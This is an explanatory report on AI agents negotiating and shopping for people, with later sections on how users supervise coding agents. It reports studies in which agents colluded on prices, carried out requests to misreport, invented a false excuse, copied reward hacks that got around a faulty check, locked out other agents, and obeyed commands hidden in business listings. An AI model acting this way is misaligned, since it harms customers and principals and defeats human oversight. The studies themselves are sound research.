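Every group played three games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same AI model. The "Advisor" suggested a move, which the player could change. The "Coach" commented on a move the player had planned. The "Delegate" moved for the player, who could read its reasons but could not veto the move.

In an earlier study with the same game, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the Advisor and 2.6 for the Coach. But making three comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one will show an effect by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, even the Delegate's effect was not statistically significant.

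When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. Many gave trust and control as reasons. They had not been told that the model was better at the game than most people, so they weren't knowingly giving up winnings to keep control.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's apparent advantage to what they call a human filter. Trades that began with an AI-assisted offer created more value than trades people proposed alone, but people using the Advisor or the Coach often changed or ignored the suggestions and went back to cautious, even swaps. In this game, gains seem to have been smaller when people steered more.

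The time limit probably made people worse at screening the model's suggestions. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten of them to produce its advice. The delay left people less time to think about a suggestion but hardly affected the Delegate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hurried review than about review in general. A tenant with a day to consider an offer might improve on her agent's work. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that an involved user raised payouts by 13.7% on average in tests with simulated users.

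The chips also had fixed values, so the model could not get a player's preferences wrong. Preferences about leases and books are harder to capture. Overruling an agent about a chip is usually a mistake, but someone who overrules it about an apartment may have information the agent lacks.

In the experiment behind *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), an AI system was brought in only after two people had negotiated a deal themselves. It talked to them about what they wanted and proposed changes that might benefit both, which they could adopt or reject. With this design, each person can compare the proposed changes with a deal they already understand, but they are saved none of the work of negotiating.

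Zhu and colleagues also found that agents could help people who weren't using them. When people made offers by hand, the accepted ones produced an average joint gain of 3.11 in games with access to the Delegate, compared with 2.68 in games with the Advisor. The researchers think the Delegate's better proposals improved trading for the whole group. This is encouraging for people without agents, but a chip trade can benefit both sides, so the finding may not apply to competition for an apartment, which only one applicant can get.

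The game hid who was using AI, and the benefit might also shrink if people knew they were dealing with an agent. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which 3,552 people played classic economic games. When people knew that the other player was a language model, they showed less trust, fairness and cooperation than they did towards a person. A human landlord might therefore treat a tenant's agent worse than the tenant herself.

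### Fairness and honesty through an agent

Using an agent can also change how a person behaves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they programmed an agent in advance than when they played directly. A likely reason is that someone who has to decide beforehand how an agent will respond to a low offer can't react in anger when the offer arrives.

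Advance decisions have also helped groups in games where members must together reach a target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when each member chose or programmed an agent to play for them. But the gains were very unequal, which Han and colleagues think may explain why most participants said they would rather play the game themselves. A landlord and a tenant might likewise agree more often through agents but be unhappy with how the agents divided the benefit.

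People appear no more willing to excuse unfairness when it comes from a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how acceptable various ways of dividing money were when a language model acted for someone. When the other person could not refuse, participants found a stingy split less acceptable from a model than from a human.

The findings on honesty are more concerning. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten private die rolls and paid them a cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, gave almost the same results.

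| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Did it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. In this task, a machine can raise the profit only by misreporting, but the person who turns the dial never has to tell it to misreport. Similarly, a tenant who tells her agent to do whatever it takes to get the apartment never has to decide whether to overstate her income.

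When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. People didn't ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%. So the way people give instructions seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

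Human and AI agents differed much more in their responses. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the rates may not hold for current models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty were less effective.

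The models were easier to steer than the human agents because they did what their principals wanted, but this hurt whoever relied on the reports. If every applicant's agent obeyed in this way, applicants would have firm control over their own agents, but landlords would have less reason to believe any application.

Agents can also say false things that nobody asked for. In *Project Deal*, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog blamed its slow reply on having just moved into a new place, one of several details it had made up. The lie did no harm, and the two people and the dog still met. But if an agent made up something similar about a tenant's job, she could lose the lease, and she might never learn what her agent had said.

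In the later die-roll and tax experiments, participants did the task themselves and also delegated it to people and to machines. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people should always have the option not to delegate, or that not delegating should be the default. But where landlords' agents answer only other agents, a tenant who didn't delegate would be shut out of the market.

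## Simulated markets and groups made up of agents

No city yet has a rental market where agents deal only with one another, so researchers have to simulate one to study it. They invent people with preferences, budgets and costs, and give each person an agent. Because they chose these values, they can calculate the best possible result and measure how far the agents fall short of it. They can also rerun the same market with a different model, or with one model acting for everybody.

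In a mixed market, a person may question an odd price or refuse a strange clause, so it's hard to tell whether the agents or that person kept the market working. A simulation rules out such intervention, but its invented principals also never complain, switch agents or go to court. Their wishes fit into a few lines of text, so the agents have less to misunderstand than they did with real readers' taste in books. Researchers can use simulations to find the mistakes people would have to catch, but not to test whether people would catch them.

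### Haggling between two agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the Zhu of the chip-trading game) had pairs of agents negotiate over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. Both agents knew the list price. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Budgets ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so in some negotiations the right move was to walk away. Each of the nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

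OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall and GPT-3.5 worst. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's agent. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's agent. If this holds for leases, landlords have more to gain from a better agent than tenants do.

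Some agents also did things that their instructions ruled out.

| Failure | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Buyer's agent goes over budget | 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.3% for GPT-3.5, under 5% for the other seven models |
| Seller's agent sells below cost | 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% for GPT-3.5, about 2% or less for the others |
| Buyer's agent pays more than the list price | Four of the nine models, mostly with high budgets |
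| Talks reach the last round with no deal and no refusal | Mostly weaker buyers' agents with low budgets |

Overpaying often began when the seller's agent asked about the budget. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller's agent then aimed for that figure. If this happened to a tenant who allowed her agent up to $2,500 a month for the $2,400 apartment, she could pay $1,200 a year more than the advertised rent. So the spending limits that looked useful in Project Deal also carry a risk. Agents with bigger budgets also got smaller discounts, by up to nine percentage points, though part of that gap is automatic because a small budget only allows deals with a big discount.

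A weak agent can cost its user money without breaking any rule. Zhu and colleagues compared seven pairs of models on the 39 negotiations in which every pair reached a deal. The table below applies the average discounts from three of those pairs to a car listed at $30,000 that cost the dealer $24,000.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Price | Dealer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
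| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $28,167 | $4,167 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $29,103 | $5,103 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $24,795 | $795 |

The buyer with the weak agent pays $936 too much. She would probably never find out, because she still got $897 off. The dealer with the weak agent loses $3,372, about four-fifths of his profit. Zhu and colleagues put the loss to such sellers at 14%, but they measure it against the price, which also has to cover what the dealer paid for the car.

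All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones rarely make the crudest mistakes. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never broke a price limit, never agreed to a deal when no price could suit both sides, and closed at least 98% of the deals that were possible. Among the models that nearly always closed, the average share of the available gain still ranged from 52% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. If a tenant would pay up to $2,500 a month and her landlord would accept $2,200, that difference is worth about $52 a month to her.

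The newest model, Opus 4.7, won slightly less than Opus 4.6. Every model won less when the other side's messages contained real hints about its attitude. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording led the models to make needless concessions and that pressure led them to make poor decisions.

The other side in that test was a scripted program. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models from 2025 bargained with each other, and most of them agreed less than 2% of the time to a deal that hurt their own user. But when any deal would hurt somebody, o3 as the buyer got sellers' agents to accept a loss 5% of the time and hurt its own user only 0.1% of the time. An agent that seldom makes such mistakes may make more of them against a strong opponent.

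An agent can also get a good price without serving its user faithfully. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal agents that had to respect their users' privacy and consent under pressure from institutions. The models represented their users faithfully in 6% to 75% of cases, while a simple rule-based program did so in 92%. Almost half of the agreements the models reached were unfaithful, but 29% of those still left the user with a gain, so a user who checked only the price would have approved them.

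Buying the best general model does not guarantee everyone an equal agent either. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the researchers trained a fairly small model specifically to sell, and it scored 0.58 on their scale, which penalises rule-breaking. GPT-5.1 scored 0.12, and eight of the 12 models without this training scored below zero. A large property company could afford such training much more easily than a tenant.

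### A marketplace with a hundred customers

Two agents haggling over one car have nobody else to turn to. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a whole market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one of them. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The gain from a purchase was

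*V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what it is worth to the customer to get everything she asked for, *F* is 1 if the business provides all of it and 0 if anything is missing, and *P* is the price. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price. If a dish costs $11 on average, a customer who gets it for $10 with outdoor seating gains $12. Without the seating, she loses $10.

When a perfect search gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the largest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and page through the results, though the leading commercial models still beat a shopper who knew every menu and price but nothing about the seating.

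Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might otherwise have done better. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this didn't improve its results. The economists' case for easy search assumes that agents can use what they find, which these agents often failed to do.

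The speed of a business's reply had an even larger effect. Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold. They describe this as speed beating quality and argue that agents would ignore a better offer if it came late. But a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, and they report no separate test in which the late offer was clearly better, so their results don't show how much customers lose when agents favor the first offer.

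It is unclear whether newer models wait for a second offer, but they still show a related bias towards options in certain positions on a list. The leading models in Magentic Marketplace were almost free of this bias, but other tests found it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an experiment in which shopping agents built on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small GPT-5.4 models chose between tools with identical descriptions, and the share for the tool listed first was about 72 percentage points higher. Claude models tended to prefer the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that AI shoppers strongly favoured the first option.

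### A weakness that every buyer shares

Suppose two moving companies do equally good work. One charges $500 and takes an hour to reply, while the other charges $600 and replies at once. If 1,000 people choose for themselves, perhaps 200 pick the expensive company for various reasons. Together they overpay by $20,000, and the cheaper company still gets 800 customers. If everyone instead uses an agent that takes the first offer nine times out of ten, the overpayment rises to $90,000 and the cheaper company gets 100 customers.

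That company now has little reason to keep its price at $500. The customers whose agents compare prices already buy from it, so a further price cut would attract almost nobody. It would do better to buy a faster reply system and charge $600 too. Then even a person with a careful agent pays $600, because nobody offers the job for $500 any more. When most buyers share a bias, it changes what sellers offer, so it affects more than the biased buyers themselves. The preference for AI-written text could change the market in the same way, by rewarding sellers for their prose.

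A shared bias is also easier to exploit profitably. A landlord gains much more from a trick that works on a model used by half the tenants in a city than from one that works on one agent in ten. The best protection may be for people to use a variety of models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models differed considerably in how they weighed price, ratings and delivery when choosing sellers on Amazon. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that models responded to sellers' marketing in partly similar ways. A platform could also remove the reward for speed, for example by holding all offers for an hour and then showing them together.

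Agents that run on the same model can behave very similarly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their copy of the project the same name. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. All of them tried to get ahead by sending repeated requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude.

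### High prices without an agreement

Agents that think alike may also stop competing. Economists study this with a game in which several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose the product costs sellers $10 and 100 customers will each pay up to $15. If two sellers both charge $15, they split the customers and earn $250 each. If one drops his price to $14.99, he takes all the customers and earns $499. His rival has the same incentive, so in a single round the price should fall to about $10.

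If the game repeats, a seller has to consider revenge. Suppose that once anyone undercuts, everybody charges $10 from then on. Let *n* be the number of sellers, and let each seller value a dollar in the next round at *δ* dollars now. A seller who keeps to the high price gets 1/*n* of the joint profit in every round, which is worth 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) of one round's profit in total. A seller who undercuts gets almost all of it once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high therefore pays if

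*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two sellers need a *δ* of at least 0.5, and eight need at least 0.875. So patient sellers can keep prices high without communicating, but the theory doesn't predict whether they will.

AI agents often coordinate their prices. Anthropic put between three and eight of them in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they had openly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. In that case, a regulator would find no incriminating messages.

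*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" to describe algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. Older pricing programs often needed long training before they could do this, which made the danger fairly remote, but language models can start from written instructions.

The way agents are set up matters as much as the model they use. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using language models to set prices. Agents that chose a new price every round, after reading the full history of their rivals' prices, could keep prices high when they played against each other. Agents that worked from a summary of past results and revised their plans only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.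 When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes kept its price high while another repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both priced above cost.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices. Their results also suggest that limiting what pricing agents can see of their rivals might lower prices. That would be difficult in apartment rentals, because landlords have to advertise their rents.

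*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most of these experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. A mix of patient and impatient sellers could make high prices harder to sustain. But if high prices did hold in a rental market, each landlord would only have to tell his agent to get a good rent. The tenant's agent might then do its job perfectly and still bring her the lowest of sixty inflated offers.

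### Habits that no principal chose

High prices at least benefit the sellers, but groups of agents can also pick up behaviour that none of their principals wants. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, with predictions and methods registered before each one began.

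Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty automatic check that rejected every correct answer. The instructions forbade agents to get around the check but allowed them to report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could see its teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether the check had accepted them. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

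Rejecting cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% if it showed that it had.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from a single agent through a large group. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Three rounds after the first of the other agents had seen the cheating, the share of those others who cheated was 30% where the planted honest agents kept silent and 12% where they posted warnings.

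Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours in the later rounds, so other differences might explain part of that gap. The team experiments, which changed only what an agent saw, are stronger evidence that agents copy one another.

The cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents solved two problems in one conversation. On the second problem, 70% cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted on the first, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen such a cheat, the rate was 39%.

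Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so choosing a trusted brand would not reliably prevent cheating.

These agents wrote code as teammates, but a tenant's agent and a landlord's agent are opponents. The closest parallel in the rental market would be a developer that improves its agents with a shared record of completed deals. If tenants approve their leases without reading them closely, that record shows every clause as accepted. Agents might then treat a high exit fee as normal, even though no tenant asked for one. This is a guess based on experiments with a very different task, but it fits the argument that agents could gradually adapt to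 one another instead of to people.

### What better agents would fix

Better models seem to help most with failures that hurt everyone involved. An agent that overspends hurts its own user, so developers have a strong reason to prevent overspending, and they largely have. Models have also become more resistant to manipulation. When businesses in Magentic Marketplace advertised fake awards or hid commands for the agents in their descriptions, GPT-4o sometimes sent them every payment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

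Some group failures are also becoming less common. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Agents running on early 2026 models sabotaged each other's work, and most of their conflicts either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. With the later Mythos 5, 98% of conflicts ended in a truce, although such powerful models often locked out the other agents first.

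In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two properties. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. So better models can make much better use of scattered information, but splitting a decision among agents still makes mistakes more likely.

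Sellers gain from high prices, and a more capable seller's agent may be better at keeping them high. Andon Labs tests models by having them run simulated vending businesses. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models had, and also performed worse. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, the next model tested, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

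Cartels of agents can also collapse. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it identified that price-fixing could be illegal, but it later moved towards it anyway. Opus 5 finished with the most money. Customers benefit when a cartel breaks up, but a landlord comparing agents by profit would have no reason to prefer one that refused to join.

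Market rules can make agents honest in ways that better models can't. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compared methods of assigning people to places. Methods that made honest rankings each participant's best strategy worked even better with agents than with people. The "Boston" method fills places by first choices and makes those assignments final, so a participant can gain by hiding a popular first choice. Under this method, the agents lied extensively whenever it helped them. A rental platform or a city could therefore choose rules that get honest applications from agents that would otherwise lie, but a tenant can't achieve this by instructing her own agent.

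## Records and surveys of how people supervise agents

Only records of real use can show how closely people check their agents' work. Companies that sell agents now have many such records. Most of the records discussed here come from programmers, because ordinary consumers only recently got capable personal agents.

### Accounts, prompts and errands

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas without being asked. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. About 385 million people live in those two countries, so fewer than three in 100 had an account. OpenAI offers a competing agent called Dots.

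Someone who opens an account hasn't yet delegated anything. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt. People who gave no prompt may only have read its suggestions, and those who did may only have asked for advice without delegating a task.

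Web traffic gives a rough idea of what agents do. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cites data from the security company HUMAN in which Muse made an average of 72% of daily requests from AI agents. Of Muse's requests, 84% went to product and search pages, so Muse looking at goods made up about 60% of all agent traffic in the data. These requests don't measure purchases, because an agent may look at dozens of products before it buys one, or buy nothing.

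| Count | Figure | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People in the US and Canada with a Muse account | Over 10 million | Whether they came back |
| People who use Muse in some way each week | Over 4 million | Whether they asked it for anything |
| People who prompt Muse each week | Over 3 million | Whether they wanted an answer or an errand |
| Muse's share of requests from AI agents | 72% | How many requests ended in a purchase |

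Some shops block AI agents. Amazon shows an error message about an "unauthorized AI agent" when Muse tries to buy something, though Walmart encourages agents to visit its site. Muse users have also had trouble at Delta, Yelp, eBay and Pizza Hut. Mousicos suggests that Amazon may be protecting its own AI shopping tools. A Muse user who wants something from Amazon must shop by hand or use Amazon's tools, so her agent gives her no advantage there over a person without one. The number of accounts therefore overstates how many people have an agent that works where they need it.

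Businesses started using agents earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, while customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each made up a few per cent at most. The agents also booked restaurants, sent meeting reminders and watched inboxes for urgent messages. Because the sample is made up of actions rather than whole jobs, it gives extra weight to programming, where one job can involve hundreds of small edits.

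None of these figures measures how often agents deal with other agents, so the third version of the lease story remains a projection. When a person's agent books a table, for example, it may be filling in an ordinary booking form rather than dealing with another agent.

For messages and job applications, people can delegate much less and still depend heavily on AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 people who used chatbots every day. One woman in Singapore drafted her work emails with AI, and others used it to put technical job descriptions into plain language so they could tailor their applications. An American rehearsed for an interview by giving ChatGPT a personality profile of the interviewer. In each case, the person still sent the message or sat the interview.

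### Approving less, interrupting more

The best evidence on supervision comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it asks for approval before each action, such as changing a file, but users can let it approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

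One reading of the figures is that oversight is weakening, because people get tired of clicking "approve", turn off the approval prompts, and let at least nine turns in ten run without stepping in. The technology news site The Decoder summarized the figures this way, stressing that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Anthropic prefers the other reading, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch for the moments that matter. It also argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people use it with less friction, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approvals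 given in that state provide very little oversight, so a user who turns the prompts off may be giving up less than it appears from the figures.

The two averages can't settle the matter, because they don't show whether the people who turn approvals off are also the ones who interrupt. Suppose experienced users approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions, and all sessions have the same number of turns. Both of the following patterns would produce the reported 9%.

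| Possible pattern | Interruptions with automatic approval | Interruptions in other sessions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watch instead of approving | 15% of turns | 5% of turns | 9% |
| People stop approving and stop watching | 4.5% of turns | 12% of turns | 9% |

Anthropic is right under the first pattern. Under the second, people who have turned approvals off interrupt less often than beginners, and the average rises only because of people who still use approval prompts.

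Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions are the same at every level of experience, beginners interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 16 turns in 1,000 and experienced users in about 29. Whether 29 is enough depends on how many of those 1,000 turns went wrong. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions even if they were no more vigilant.

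But counting interruptions also misses a lot of supervision. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user can often wait for the result, read it and correct any mistake in the next message, which doesn't count as an interruption. Waiting until the end is harder when turns are long. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

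The experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found they couldn't control the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Records from Anthropic's own staff also fit both readings. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have paid less attention, or there may have been less to correct. For better evidence, Anthropic could plant a known number of serious mistakes in consenting users' sessions and record how many the users caught, and whether they caught them before or after the damage. It could also randomly assign experienced users to approve either every action or none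 for a month, then count the faults that reached finished software. If the group without approval prompts let through no more faults than the other, the first reading would be much less plausible.

Agents can also bring people back into decisions by asking questions. On the hardest tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. An agent that asked the tenant whether she would accept a higher rent for a lower exit fee would let her guide the negotiation without watching it. But this works only if the agent knows which questions matter to her. In Project Deal, one agent did not ask its user before buying him the same snowboard he already owned.

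Among the other companies' agents, people seemed to be less involved in harder tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. People may also have checked the finished work in ways the records don't show.

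### What a user needs to know

Someone can use an agent every day and still know little about the subject it is working on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined this difference in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent more than it corrected them. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and noticed when it broke one.

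On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Experts let the agent do more per prompt. A typical expert's prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts also got better results. A session counted as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as software that passed its tests.

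| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These comparisons adjust for the type and value of the work, the subject, the month and the user's broad occupation. They suggest that people can delegate more without losing control, provided they know what a good result looks like. Most of the benefit appeared between novice and intermediate users. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, verified success was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

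Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how the two were measured. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and a user who corrects the agent confidently may look like an expert partly because the session is going well. The measure of success can also include the user's confirmation that the work is done, which a novice might give too early or not think to give. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the software.

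If the pattern holds for renting, tenants with equally good agents would still get unequal results. Someone who has signed ten leases knows to ask about repairs and subletting, while a first-time tenant may not know that these are negotiable. Imas and colleagues found that people were similarly unequal in how well they instructed agents to bargain over a car. But if most of the gain comes from basic competence, a tenants' association could provide much of it with a good checklist. Tenants would then know what to ask for, though not necessarily whether $2,310 was a fair rent.

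### Why code is a special case

Programmers can supervise agents without reading everything they produce. In Anthropic's expertise study, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. A person reading 240 words a minute would need ten minutes to read that, and code usually takes longer than prose. Programmers can instead run the software to see whether it works, compare it with the old version, keep it from customers until they are satisfied, and return to the old version if something breaks.

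Anthropic acknowledges in its autonomy study that these features make software unusually easy to supervise, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. Bargaining is also hard to check because the tenant can't rerun last night's negotiation to see whether her agent could have got a better lease. The landlord's agent might also try to outwit her, a problem that people checking software don't face.

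Of these habits, the growing readiness to interrupt may transfer least well to an agent like the tenant's. A programmer is usually at the keyboard when Claude goes wrong, but the tenant is asleep, and her agent can close a deal in seconds, before she has a chance to interrupt. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample from other companies appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, whereas a signed lease is meant to be hard to undo. Limits set in advance and an approval just before the signature would therefore give her more control than a stop button.

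Shopping falls somewhere in between. A buyer can check that the right shoes arrived at the price on the screen, and can often return them, but she may never learn that another shop had them for $20 less. Records from programmers might also understate how carefully ordinary people supervise agents. Someone who approves hundreds of small edits a week can easily get bored, but a tenant who signs one lease a year may read it carefully. Records of how Muse users handle large purchases would be much more informative than more records from programmers.

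### What 272 experts expect

Only judgments are available for the years ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and for most questions each expert rated only the risks they knew about. Loss of human agency was a field of expertise for 127 of them.

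The experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

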